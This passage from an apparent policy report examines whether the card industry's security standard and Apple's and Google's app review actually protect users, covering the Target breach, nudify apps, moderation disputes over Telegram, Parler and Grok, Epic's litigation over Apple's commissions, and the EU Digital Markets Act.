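Something similar happened to another processor, Global Payments, in 2012. SC Magazine reported that the company was compliant when hackers broke in, and that Visa then took it off the list. Global Payments still kept processing payments. Removal from the list embarrasses a processor but is much milder than losing access to the network. Visa may have been unwilling to cut off a company that handled cards for so many merchants.

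Visa can reply that these companies passed an assessment and then let their security slip. Verizon's figures make that plausible, but they also make it less surprising that investigators find violations. Suppose that compliance gave no protection and hackers struck companies at random. If one company in seven was fully compliant, as in Verizon's 2023 sample, investigators would still find a violation in six out of seven breaches.

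A long run of breaches with no compliant victim is less impressive because companies that have been breached are judged differently from those that have not. An assessor checks a sample of systems in a company where nothing has visibly gone wrong, while an investigator can follow a thief's route through the network, where any weakness is much easier to spot. Investigators also check compliance as a standard part of their work. The template for forensic reports in a guide from Visa (2010) has a section on whether the company met the standard.

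The networks also had money at stake, because under the rules in the Genesco case Visa could recover issuers' losses only if it found a violation. This doesn't mean that investigators invent violations. But a violation found after a breach, under rules that make the finding valuable, is weak evidence that a compliant company would have been safe.

### Target

The breach at the retailer Target is perhaps the best-known test of the claim. Mulligan (2014), in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy*, gave the company's account to the US Senate. Trustwave, the firm that had investigated the Genesco breach, certified Target as compliant on 20 September 2013. Less than ten weeks later, thieves began stealing data from cards used in Target's American stores. The theft lasted from 27 November to 18 December and affected about 40 million customers.

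The intruder had stolen a supplier's login, entered Target's systems and put malicious software on the tills. The software copied data from each card's magnetic stripe before Target's system encrypted it. Target learned of the problem only when the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December, according to earlier testimony from Mulligan (2014), the company's chief financial officer.

Target missed multiple warning signs of the intrusion, according to a Senate committee report described in MPR News' *Target missed data breach warnings* (2014). The supplier had also failed to follow commonly accepted security practices. After the breach, Target (2014) announced more extensive logging, stricter separation between parts of its network and a review of suppliers' access.

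Those changes partly overlap with the standard, but they do not prove that Target had broken it, because a company that has just lost 40 million customers' card data will probably do more than the minimum. For instance, separating card systems from the rest of the network was only a recommendation in the standard.

Target may have met the standard in September and fallen out of compliance by late November. Trustwave may have missed a problem that was already there. Or Target may have complied throughout with a standard that was not enough to stop the thieves. The company had a financial reason to favour the last explanation. Target's *Form 8-K* (2014), a filing for investors, described compliance as a significant factor in the company's liability and called the card standards "inherently subjective".

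If Target complied throughout, the industry's claim is false. Otherwise, a major assessor's certificate was wrong or went out of date within ten weeks. Either way, a bank or customer that relied on the certificate in November would have been falsely reassured.

### Does the standard reduce fraud?

A standard can prevent many thefts without preventing all of them, so the Target breach does not show that the rules are useless. It matters more whether merchants lose less card data than they would have without the standard. There is some evidence that compliant companies have fewer breaches, but it is weak evidence that compliance is the cause.

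eWeek's *PCI-DSS Compliance Helps Prevent Data Breaches Despite IT Doubts* (2011) reported on a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. Among organisations that said they complied, 64% reported no breach of card data in the previous two years, compared with 38% of those that did not comply. Oddly, most of the respondents did not credit the standard. In eWeek's *PCI DSS-Compliant Companies Suffer Fewer Data Breaches*, 88% of them did not agree that compliance had a positive effect on the number of breaches.

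The respondents may have been right. A company with a good security team is likely to pass its audit and to stop hackers, but it might have stopped them without the standard. The survey also relied on companies to report their own breaches. A company with poor monitoring may not know about a theft, which would make non-compliant companies look safer than they are.

Breach investigations also provide some support. Verizon's 2018 report found that only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed card breach had met the requirement to log and monitor access, according to eWeek. In the 2023 interim assessments, 60.3% of organisations fully met that requirement. The two groups come from different years, and investigators assessed the first with hindsight, but the gap is probably too wide for hindsight to explain all of it. Poor monitoring seems to be associated with breaches, although companies that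 neglect their logs may well neglect other things too.

Park and Hastings find much higher compliance with three sets of public rules than with the card standard. They estimate compliance at 32% for the card standard, 92% for HIPAA (the American law on health data), 87% for the European Union's data protection law and 70% for an EU directive on network security. They attribute the gap partly to stronger enforcement of the public rules.

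The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the figures measure different things. The 32% is Verizon's strict interim measure for 2022. The 70% is a projection of how many EU countries would write the directive into national law, not of how many companies would follow it. For HIPAA and the data protection law, Park and Hastings calculated success from the number of penalties:

success rate = 1 − (penalty cases ÷ organisations) × 10,000

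For HIPAA in 2022, the paper divided 22 cases by between 2.5 and 3 million organisations, which gave a success rate of about 92%. This formula would give 100% to a regulator that never punished anyone, and a regulator's score would fall if it doubled its efforts and caught twice as many offenders. The claim that public enforcement produces more compliance depends on the formula, but the paper's points about the acquirer's conflict of interest do not.

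A merchant that follows the standard is probably harder to steal card data from than one that does not, because encryption, software updates and limits on access all make theft more difficult. But there is little basis for estimating how much fraud the standard has prevented, or how much of the benefit comes from the checks. A recent pass on a remote scan is particularly weak evidence that a small online shop is safe.

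### Chip cards, tokens and a better test

A fall in total fraud would not show that the common security standard had made card data safer, because card technology changed during the same years. A chip card produces data that a thief cannot easily use to make a counterfeit. Mulligan cited industry estimates from two countries that had adopted chip cards. British losses on lost and stolen cards had reportedly fallen by 67% since 2004, and Canadian losses from skimming, or copying a card's stripe, by 72% between 2008 and 2012. But the card networks also agreed on the standard in 2004 and spread it over the following years, so national totals cannot separate its effect from that of chips.

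The standard is supposed to stop thieves from getting card data, whereas the chip makes some of the stolen data less valuable. Tokenisation replaces the card number with a substitute, so a merchant may have no real number to lose. Visa waives the yearly proof requirement for merchants that rely on these technologies, which suggests that it sees them as a partial replacement for checks.

Chips and tokens do not protect everything. A chip does little for a customer who types a card number into a website. Rahaman and colleagues cite an estimate that thieves compromised 60 million American cards in 2018, after chips had become common there. A badly secured shop can also leak the real card number when a customer first sets up an account, before a token replaces it.

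A better study would count thefts traced to particular merchants and compare merchants that differ only in the checks they face. The size levels may allow this comparison, because a merchant with 6.1 million Mastercard transactions a year needs a full audit, while one with 5.9 million may need only a questionnaire. If merchants just above the cutoff had noticeably fewer thefts than those just below it, the audit would be a likely reason. Researchers would need to know each merchant's actual level, because Mastercard can move a merchant to the top level at its discretion.

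That comparison would measure the value of an audit, not of the standard, since both groups of merchants have to follow the same rules. Nevada wrote the standard into law, but merchants there were already bound to it by contract, so a change after 2010 would likewise show only what the statute added.

New requirements may offer a better test of the standard itself. The rules on payment-page scripts became mandatory in 2025, but some shops will have adopted them earlier. Researchers could compare script attacks on early and late adopters, before and after each group made the change. They would also need to compare the groups' trends before the change, because early adopters may have been more careful to begin with. Chip cards would distort the results less in this study, because they do not protect numbers that customers type into a web page.

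The card networks are best placed to provide the data. They already link fraud to particular merchants when they calculate recovery charges, and they can ask acquirers which merchants have passed which checks.

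## App stores: how apps are reviewed and what review misses

Apple and Google inspect apps before listing them in their stores, and can remove them later if they find a problem. A card network, by contrast, rarely inspects a shop's computers itself. Apple and Google also write their own rules and hear most of the appeals, so each company does work that the card industry divides among a council, networks, banks and assessors.

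### The developer agreement

To publish an iPhone app, a developer pays Apple $99 a year and accepts the Developer Program License Agreement. The agreement requires every app to follow the App Review Guidelines, a public rulebook with sections on safety, performance, business, design and legal matters. Apple can enforce the rules by ceasing to distribute the app, so it does not need an indemnity from a bank in the middle. The guidelines also make the developer responsible for everything inside the app, including advertising and analytics code from other companies.

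Apple's in-house lawyers write and update both documents, according to Apple's *App Store* (2023), a risk assessment for European regulators. Apple can change the rules without a vote or negotiation, and a developer who rejects a new version of the agreement can no longer publish. On 18 August 2026, for example, Apple announced that it was moving every developer with apps in the EU to a single set of business terms. PPC Land (2026) reported that the new terms would replace a two-track arrangement from 1 October.

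Either Apple or the developer may end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. Apple would lose one of about 60 million registered developers, while the developer may lose its whole business.

Google's agreement is similar, with a one-time $25 fee. But Android users can install apps from other stores or from websites, which iPhone users in most countries cannot do. A developer banned from Google Play therefore still has some way to reach customers. Distributing apps this way is becoming more restricted. Google planned to open identity checks to all Android developers in 2026, including those who distribute their apps outside Google Play.

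### From submission to removal

Developers with a new personal account on Google Play must have at least 12 people test an app for two weeks before they can release it. Google's tools warn them about common mistakes, such as a broken privacy policy link. After they submit the app, Google runs more than 10,000 automated safety checks on it, and human reviewers use AI to help them look for harmful patterns.

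The friends upload the app to Apple with a description, screenshots, an age rating and a privacy label, which is their own account of the data the app collects. Software scans the code, and then a human reviewer tries the app. Apple says it reviews 90% of submissions within 24 hours.

If the reviewer rejects an app, Apple tells the developers which guideline it broke. They can fix the problem and resubmit, argue with the reviewer, or appeal to the App Review Board, which is also part of Apple. Since 2020 developers have also been able to challenge the guideline itself, and Apple decides those challenges too.

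Approval is provisional. Both companies review each update, recheck published apps and respond to complaints. If Apple removes the photo editor, new customers cannot download it, but it usually stays on the phones of people who already have it.

The friends could also lose their developer account. According to ADR Center's *App removed from Google Play or developer account terminated*, a guide from a body that settles such disputes, Google then removes all the developer's apps and closes any linked accounts. It also closes any new account the developer opens. A serious violation in one app can therefore end a business that has ten, though the developer gets one appeal.

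### How often developers win

Apple publishes more about its decisions than Google does. The table uses Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* and Google's review of the same year.

| 2025 | Apple | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 | No figure given |
| Submissions rejected (Apple) or apps blocked (Google) | 2,093,244 | Over 1.75 million |
| Published apps removed | 166,899 | No figure given |
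| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | Over 80,000 |
| Appeals against app removals | 26,305 | No figure given |
| Apps restored on appeal | 423 | No figure given |

Apple rejected 23% of submissions. It later approved 387,087 submissions it had first rejected, which means many developers fix the problem or persuade the reviewer. Developers do much worse after Apple removes an app, when only 1.6% of appeals succeed. About 5% of developers' appeals against the loss of an account succeed.

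Apple says few of these appeals succeed because most come from developers it removed for fraud or illegality. That is plausible, since fraud was the reason for nearly all the account closures. But appeals would also rarely succeed if Apple seldom admitted mistakes, and nobody outside the company rechecks a sample of its decisions.

European figures are a little more informative because EU law requires extra ways to complain. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists 48 complaints from EU businesses in the year to July 2025. Apple reversed five of the decisions, or about 10%.

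Google reversed more decisions. In the first half of 2025, it upheld 17,513 of its decisions about Google Play after complaints and reversed 7,179, or 29% of the complaints it decided, according to its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). These figures may include complaints about deleted customer reviews, so the rate for apps alone could be quite different.

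Europeans can also take a dispute to an independent body. These bodies decided 11 Google Play cases in the same six months and fully reversed Google's decision in six of them. Google implemented none of the rulings against it, and EU law does not make them binding. Eleven cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that an outside appeal may achieve little if the store can ignore the result.

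### Why rejections do not measure safety

Both companies present large numbers of blocked apps as evidence that their stores are safe. But customers need to know how many harmful apps get through, and they can't work that out from the number of rejections. For example, a store that receives 1,000 harmful apps and blocks 900 lets in 100, while a store that receives 200 and blocks 190 lets in only 10, despite blocking far fewer.

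Google's recent figures are hard to interpret for this reason. It blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports the company's explanation that better defences have discouraged bad actors. The number of banned accounts also fell, from 333,000 in 2023 to 158,000 in 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. Deterrence may well be the reason, but the figures could also fall if reviewers were missing more bad apps. If the figures had risen, Google could have cited that as proof that its checks were working.

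Many rejections also have little to do with danger. Apple cited its performance rules, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished apps, in about 65% of rejections in 2025. It cited its safety rules in about 7%, although some privacy violations fall under its legal rules instead. One submission can break several rules, and a developer who submits the same faulty app three times can add three rejections to the total.

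Removal counts have a similar problem. Apple removed 82,509 apps in 2024, according to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*, and about twice as many in 2025. But 72,271 of the 2025 removals were part of a clean-up of outdated apps. Apple removed only 360 under its rule on sexual and pornographic content.

EU law also requires the largest platforms to hire an outside auditor. In one such audit report, Apple (2025) asserted that its store complied with the law in all material respects, apart from some exceptions. The audit concerns Apple's duties as a platform, so customers could not learn from it how many harmful apps they might find, even if the result were perfect.

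### What gets past review

Independent researchers have to look for harmful apps themselves. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021), one of the largest studies of Android malware, used data from security software on 12 million devices over four months in 2019. About 0.6% of the apps installed from Google Play were malicious or otherwise unwanted, compared with 3.2% of those from rival app markets.

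Google Play therefore seems to have been much safer than the alternatives. It still supplied about two-thirds of the unwanted apps, because it accounted for 87% of installations. The study did not test what would have happened without review, and Google has added many checks since.

Scams are harder to detect with software because the code may be harmless. In 2021 *The Washington Post* examined the 1,000 highest-earning apps in Apple's store and judged that nearly 2% were scams, which had taken an estimated $48 million from customers. These apps were among the most visible in the store, so obscurity can hardly explain why Apple overlooked them. More recently, 9to5Mac found many apps that posed as OpenAI's video app Sora 2, some with steep weekly fees.

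False privacy labels can be even easier to get past a reviewer. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps from the British store. About a fifth were labelled as collecting no data. Of those, 80% contained at least one tracking library, and 69% contacted a known tracking company as soon as the researchers opened them. Contacting a tracker at first launch is much stronger evidence of a false label than containing a tracking library, which the app may never use.

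A reviewer sees only what the app does during the review. Much of an app often runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can change it later without another review. An app can also behave differently for reviewers. In 2017 *The New York Times* reported that Uber had used a method of identifying iPhones that Apple prohibited, and had hidden it by turning it off around Apple's headquarters. Engineers elsewhere noticed it anyway, and Uber complied after Apple's chief executive threatened to remove the app.

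Reviewers probably don't have much time either. PPC Land reported that Apple's EU filing for the first half of 2026 listed 687 content moderators. If those people alone had handled every submission in 2025, each would have reviewed about 53 a day, with about nine minutes for each. This estimate is rough because the filing may leave out some reviewers, and software does part of the work.

Google's reviewers are unevenly spread across languages. In the first half of 2025, Google counted 26 people who could review Google Play content in German, one in Finnish and none in Bulgarian or Latvian. It uses translation tools to fill some of the gaps.

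### AI apps

AI apps are harder to review because their output depends on what the user types. A reviewer could try a hundred harmless requests and never see the harmful picture that a customer's request later produces.

Apple and Google have added rules for apps that use AI. In November 2025 Apple changed its privacy guideline to require apps to disclose when they share personal data with others, "including with third-party AI", and get the user's explicit permission first. A reviewer can check that the app asks for permission, but it is much harder to check whether the developer's server later passes the data to an AI company, because that happens after the data has left the phone. Google requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results from inside the app.

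The clearest test of app review so far involves "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. Google specifically bans apps that "claim to undress people". Apple bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy".

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could create such images (Campaign for Accountability, *TTP Report*, 2026). Mobile Marketing Reads noted that 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times, although many probably wanted them for harmless edits. Each company removed more than two dozen apps after the group and the broadcaster CNBC contacted it.

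The Tech Transparency Project then tested whether the stores' own search boxes led people to such apps. For *Dangerous by Design*, published in April, its testers set up new accounts and searched for seven terms, including "nudify", "undress" and "face swap". They downloaded the top ten results for each term, which came to 46 different apps from Apple and 49 from Google. They then tried to use the apps to undress fictional women in computer-generated pictures.

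In testing, 18 of the apps from Apple's store (39%) and 20 of those from Google's (41%) produced images of nude or scantily clad people. Both stores also ran advertisements for nudify apps among the search results. As the testers typed, the search boxes sometimes suggested phrases that led to more nudify apps. Across the two stores, 31 of the nudify apps were rated as suitable for minors.

Those percentages do not describe the stores as a whole, because the testers chose search terms likely to find this kind of app. They also counted some apps that would only put a woman in a bikini. Kindroid, the maker of an AI companion app that did this, answered that swimwear is not sexual content. But the testers used only free features, so they may have missed apps that undress people for a fee. The results are strong evidence of a failure in review, since anyone at either company could have run the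 same searches.

After the watchdog and Bloomberg News shared the findings, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. Some developers had already changed their apps after the January report. DreamFace, which had made a woman topless in the first test, now showed her only in a bikini.

In July San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters. He wanted eight apps removed from Apple's store and five from Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reported that Apple had removed several within days. The stores can act quickly once someone gives them a list, but they seem much worse at finding such apps themselves.

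The problem had not gone away by December. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites a *Wired* investigation of a network of more than 400 apps that could make sexual deepfakes. Sherman, who campaigns against nudify apps, also cites an estimate that Apple and Google have earned $3.9 billion from them. But that figure includes apps such as the chatbot Grok, which many people pay to use for other purposes, so it probably overstates what the stores earn from fake nudes.

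### Making an app moderate its users

A store cannot read every post in a social media app, so it requires the developer to do some of the moderation. Apple's guidelines require any app with user-generated content to filter objectionable material, respond to reports and let people block abusive users. If the developer does this badly, Apple can refuse to distribute the app until the moderation improves.

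Apple removed the messaging app Telegram in February 2018 after learning that people were using it to share child sexual abuse material. Telegram deleted the material, banned the users responsible and added safeguards. The app was back within about a day.

Apple removed Tumblr, a blogging site, from its store that November for a similar reason. The app returned in December, after Tumblr announced a ban on nearly all adult content, most of which was legal. Tumblr presented the ban as a separate decision, but the timing suggests that the removal at least added to the pressure. In 2022 Matt Mullenweg, whose company had since bought Tumblr, named app stores and card companies among the reasons the old policy could not return.

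The social network Parler resisted for longer. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Google suspended the app, and Apple gave Parler 24 hours to produce a moderation plan before removing it too. Apple readmitted the app in May with stricter filters. Parler hid posts labelled as hateful from iPhone users but kept them visible elsewhere, so Apple's pressure changed the iPhone app more than the network. Google did not readmit Parler until September 2022.

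X and Grok were a harder case because both belonged to Elon Musk's xAI and had many users. In early January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexual images of real women and of children, and sharing them on X. On 9 January, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove both apps, at least temporarily, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Neither store removed X or Grok. Apple replied to the senators on 30 January, but the letter became public only in April, when NBC News obtained a copy. Apple wrote that it had found both apps in violation and had asked for a moderation plan. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple rejected xAI's first update. Apple decided that the next version of X had largely fixed the problem but Grok had not, and warned that it could remove Grok. It approved a Grok update after more changes. iDrop News' *The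 Grok-Apple Standoff* noted that Google had not made any reply public by April.

Refusing an update is a milder punishment than removal, but it is probably a more credible threat against a popular app, because Apple loses little while the developer cannot deliver new features. However, people who already had Grok could keep using the version that broke the rules, and others could still download it while Apple negotiated. The senators had asked for removal first and fixes afterwards, which is how Apple had treated Telegram.

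The pressure seems to have had some effect. When the Tech Transparency Project tested Grok's own app for its April report, the app refused to undress women in uploaded photos. But other developers could still use Grok's image generator in their apps. One such app, Uncensored AI, displayed a warning that xAI might process the testers' pictures, the kind of disclosure Apple's privacy rule calls for. It then produced an image of a woman naked from the waist up. The developer told the project that he had "no idea" Grok could produce such extreme content, and tightened the app's settings himself.

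## App stores: when the rule-maker is also a competitor

Apple decides which apps most iPhone owners can install, and it also sells apps of its own. Apple Music competes with Spotify, which needs Apple's approval for every update to its iPhone app. Google is in a similar position on Android. A store rule that protects customers can therefore also protect the store's income, and it is rarely clear from the wording which purpose mattered more.

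Apple's ban on payment links is the best-documented example. Until 2024, its guidelines barred apps in the American store from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that sent customers to a payment system other than Apple's. A game developer that sold virtual coins inside its app, where Apple usually kept 30% of the price, could not use the app to tell players that the same coins cost less on its website.

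The ban had a plausible safety purpose. A link can lead to a fake shop that steals card numbers, and a developer can change a web page after a reviewer approves it. But the ban covered honest shops too, and Apple earned a commission on every sale that stayed inside the app. If fraud had been the only concern, Apple could have allowed links to registered websites and removed the apps that abused them.

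### Safety, convenience and the 30% commission

Apple argues that a single store helps it keep out malware and scams, and that customers who trust the store are more willing to try apps from unfamiliar companies. A single checkout lets customers see all their purchases, cancel subscriptions and ask for refunds in one place. Apple also wants payment for the technology it licenses to developers, and collecting a commission at its own checkout is much easier than billing thousands of companies. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, warned a court in its *Amicus Brief* that forcing Apple to give developers free access could weaken its protection of customers' data and its own intellectual property.

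Developers object mainly to the size of the commission, but they also complain about delays and mistaken rejections. Epic Games (2026), the maker of *Fortnite*, told the US Supreme Court that Apple had spent well over a decade suppressing competition to its payment system.

Apple's commission is a particular problem for developers that compete with Apple. If a music service charges $10 a month in its iPhone app and Apple takes 30%, the service has $7 left to pay musicians and run its business. Apple Music can charge the same price without paying a competitor for access to customers. In 2024 the European Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for preventing music services from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere.

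A store's owner can also favour its own apps in search results. In 2019 *The New York Times* found that Apple's apps had recently ranked first for at least 700 search terms. Apple denied favouring them but adjusted its software so that fewer of them appeared at the top.

Apple weakens the argument for a single checkout by requiring its payment system only for digital goods. Someone who orders a taxi or a meal in an iPhone app pays through the developer's own checkout, and Apple takes no commission. At the time of Epic's lawsuit, Apple's system handled at most 3% of purchases made inside apps. Apple replied that it could confirm the delivery of digital goods before taking payment, but the evidence showed that it only asked the developer whether the goods had arrived.

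### What the 2021 judgment accepted

In August 2020 Epic deliberately broke its contract by adding its own payment option to *Fortnite*. Apple removed the game, and Epic sued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court in northern California, heard the case in May 2021 and ruled that September.

The judge accepted that app review made iPhones safer and helped with privacy and fraud. The phone's operating system confines each app and asks the user before sharing photos or location, but it cannot protect a user who is tricked into saying yes. A human reviewer can notice that a simple game has no reason to ask for health data, or that an app does not match its description. Apple's former head of app review put the error rate at about 15% in 2015, which the judge considered relatively small.

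However, she was not persuaded that review required a single store. Apple could review an app and then return it to the developer to sell elsewhere. It already did something similar on Macs through notarisation, scanning programs and certifying them for distribution outside its store. Apple had considered a comparable arrangement when it designed the iPhone.

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, testified that Macs had a malware problem compared with iPhones. The judge gave his testimony little weight, partly because Apple had tools for collecting malware data on Macs but not on iPhones. A company that defends a restriction on safety grounds should be able to measure the harm the restriction prevents.

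The judge also found that the 30% rate had no demonstrated connection to the value of Apple's technology. But Epic failed to prove its federal antitrust claims, and Apple could keep its single store and its compulsory checkout for purchases inside apps. An appeal court agreed in 2023, in a ruling reproduced in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026). It reasoned that Apple's closed system gives customers a choice they would otherwise lack, because people who value security can buy an iPhone and those who prefer lower prices can buy an Android phone.

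Epic did win its challenge to the ban on links. Gonzalez Rogers held that the ban broke California's Unfair Competition Law, the general statute that had helped Genesco against Visa. She wrote that Apple "contractually enforces silence" and had offered no justification beyond a claim of entitlement. She ordered Apple to stop prohibiting links to other ways to pay. The order was one page long and did not mention commissions.

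An Australian court weighed the same security argument differently. Sinha (2025), in *Why App Store security is no longer Apple's silver bullet*, reported that Justice Jonathan Beach accepted that a central store had security benefits but ruled that they did not outweigh the damage to competition. He held that Apple could have both a genuine security purpose and a substantial anticompetitive purpose. His approach seems more realistic than looking for a single motive, because a company with both purposes has little incentive to look for a safer rule that earns it less.

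### A fee on purchases outside the store

The American order took effect in January 2024, after Apple's appeals failed. Apple then allowed links but charged a 27% commission on anything a customer bought within seven days of following one.

Apple arrived at this scheme after considering two proposals in 2023, according to Judge Milan Smith (2025) in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc*. One had no commission but tight restrictions on the design of links, and the other had a 27% commission but few restrictions. Apple combined the 27% commission with the tight restrictions.

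On a hypothetical $10 purchase inside an app, Apple takes $3 and the developer keeps $7. If the customer instead paid through a link to the developer's website, where processing the payment costs 5%, the developer would keep $9.50 if Apple charged no commission. The developer would still earn less than it would in the app if more than about 26% of customers gave up before paying. With Apple's 27% commission, the developer would keep only $6.80 even if nobody gave up.

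Apple had made similar calculations. It believed the three-point discount was too small to persuade many developers to use links. It also studied how many customers would have to abandon a purchase before a developer would be better off with Apple's checkout.

The restrictions made such losses more likely. A link could appear on only one page of the app. It had to be plain text, with no visible button around it, and use one of five approved templates. Each time customers tapped it, they saw a screen warning that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases on the web. The warning is perhaps the easiest part of the scheme to defend, since it can be a reasonable safety measure, but customers who order a taxi through another company's checkout do not see one.

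In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in wilful contempt of court. She wrote that it "at every turn chose the most anticompetitive option", and that its vice-president of finance had lied under oath. Phillip Schiller, a senior executive, had argued for compliance, but Tim Cook, then the chief executive, had ignored him. The judge banned any commission on purchases outside apps and asked federal prosecutors to consider a criminal contempt case. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Dealt Stinging Court Defeat on App Store Sales Commissions* reported that Apple strongly disagreed with the ruling but promised to comply while it appealed.

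The findings relied heavily on internal documents that Apple produced only under a court order. Apple claimed legal privilege over more than a third of the relevant documents, then withdrew about 42% of those claims after a magistrate judge rejected most of the ones he examined. A developer reading the new guidelines could see the fee and the warning screen but not the calculations behind them, which an ordinary compliance audit would probably have missed too.

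### The appeal and the Supreme Court

The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but reversed the permanent ban on commissions, because the ban punished Apple without letting it comply by charging a reasonable fee.

The appeal court recommended that Apple recover only the costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to coordinate the links, plus some compensation for its intellectual property, but nothing for the security and privacy features it offers with them. If the lower court follows this advice, Apple could still protect customers who use the links but could no longer use that protection to justify a higher fee. The appeal court also suggested that a technical committee help set the rate, as in Epic's separate case against Google.

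On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal. The justices will decide whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the spirit of an order that did not mention the conduct (Indie Tooling, 2026, *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers*). In November, 32 states and Washington, DC, backed Epic, as did Spotify and Microsoft (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). The court will hear arguments on 11 January 2027.

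The answer matters for other private regulators too, because a company can rewrite its contract much faster than a court can rewrite an order. If only the order's exact words count, a company that loses a case can replace the forbidden rule with a new one with nearly the same effect. Apple can reply that a business needs to know in advance what an order forbids, especially when a violation could lead to criminal charges.

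For now, American developers pay no commission on purchases made through links. In August 2026 Apple asked Gonzalez Rogers to approve a standard rate of 15%, with 10% for subscription renewals and 5% for small developers. Epic says Apple's own figures support a rate of zero.

### Europe's Digital Markets Act

The EU wrote general rules for the largest platforms instead of relying only on lawsuits. Its Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies that control services many businesses need to reach their customers. The European Commission designated Apple a gatekeeper in September 2023. AFP's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026) reported that Apple failed to overturn the decision to apply the act to its App Store and the iPhone's operating system.

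A gatekeeper must let people install apps and app stores from other companies. It must allow developers to promote outside offers "free of charge", and it cannot force them to use its payment system. Its terms for access to the store must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. It may protect its devices against dangerous apps, but only with measures that it has justified as strictly necessary and proportionate. In the American case, by contrast, Epic had to prove that Apple's restrictions were unlawful.

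Apple allowed rival app stores on European iPhones in 2024, but every app must still pass Apple's notarisation, wherever the developer distributes it. This review is more limited than the one for Apple's own store. Software and human reviewers look for malware, fraud and misleading descriptions, but do not apply most of Apple's rules on taste, content and business models.

Apple also introduced a fee of €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million, according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026). For a game with three million first annual installations and €200,000 in yearly sales, the fee would have been €1 million, five times its sales. Developers could avoid the fee by staying on Apple's old terms, but then they could not use a rival store. Although no rule prohibited developers of popular apps with low revenue from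 using rival stores, the terms discouraged them from doing so.

In April 2025 the Commission found that Apple had broken the act by restricting what developers could tell customers about outside offers. It fined Apple €500 million and ordered it to remove the restrictions. Apple relaxed them but added new charges. The single set of terms that took effect in October 2026 removed the installation fee and several of the other charges.

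| How the customer buys digital goods | EU standard rate from October 2026 | US standard rate in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's checkout | 26% | 30% |
| Another checkout inside an App Store app | 20% | Not allowed |
| Website, through a link | 15% | 0% (Apple proposes 15%) |
| App from outside the App Store | 5% | Not available |

Apple (2026) announced that the new terms resolved its disagreements with the Commission. A Commission spokesperson welcomed them but said officials would monitor how Apple applied them. A developer can promote an outside offer "free of charge" but still owes 15% of the sale, so the EU has apparently settled for a lower fee rather than none. The agreement came almost three years after the Commission designated Apple, so a statute written for the purpose did not produce quick results either.

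### Are users less safe?

There is little evidence so far that opening European iPhones to other stores has harmed users. Sinha reports that Federighi, under cross-examination in Australia, conceded that the EU's change had not been catastrophic, though he also said that Europeans now had a compromised experience. The concession carries some weight because it hurt Apple's case. But he made it in 2024, within months of the change, when rival stores probably had few customers.

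Android has a much longer record with rival stores. In the malware study described earlier, unwanted apps made up a much larger share of installations from rival markets than from Google Play. That is a good reason to worry about stores that check very little, but it is less relevant to European iPhones, where Apple still notarises every app and the operating system limits what each app can do. A rival store could also be stricter than Apple's, as a Disney store for children might be.

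The European arrangement does let in content that Apple would reject. In February 2025 a pornography app called Hot Tub became available through AltStore PAL, an independent store. Apple warned that such apps put children at risk, although its own store has carried "nudify" apps rated as suitable for minors.

The most useful figure would be the share of harmful apps among European installations from each store, but nobody seems to have published it. Without it, the safest conclusion is that distributing apps outside the App Store with a basic security check has not caused an obvious disaster. Nobody has tested unchecked distribution on ordinary iPhones.

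### When a government wants an app removed

A single store also gives governments a single company to pressure, and China is the clearest case. In 2017 Apple removed apps for getting around internet censorship from its Chinese store because their developers had no government licence. In April 2024 it removed WhatsApp and Threads after China's internet regulator, citing national security, ordered it to.

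Apple removed 1,474 apps at governments' request in 2022, 1,435 of them in China, according to its first yearly transparency report. The total includes removals for ordinary licensing reasons, such as games without the permit that Chinese law requires, so it doesn't measure political censorship.

Apple can reply that it has to follow the law wherever it operates, and that leaving China would deprive its customers there of every other app. More stores might not help either, since a determined government could give each one the same order. But a Chinese iPhone user, unlike many Android users, has no practical alternative once Apple removes an app.

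A government can sometimes get an app removed without issuing a formal order. In October 2019 Apple removed HKmap.live, an app that showed the location of police during the Hong Kong protests, a day after a Chinese state newspaper criticised the company for allowing it. Apple said people had used the app to target officers. The app's developers denied this, and their website continued to work.

In a similar case in the United States in October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an iPhone app that let people report sightings of immigration agents. Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, had demanded its removal that same day. The government argued that the app put agents in danger. Apple told the developer, Joshua Aaron, that law enforcement had provided information about safety risks, and cited its rule against objectionable content.

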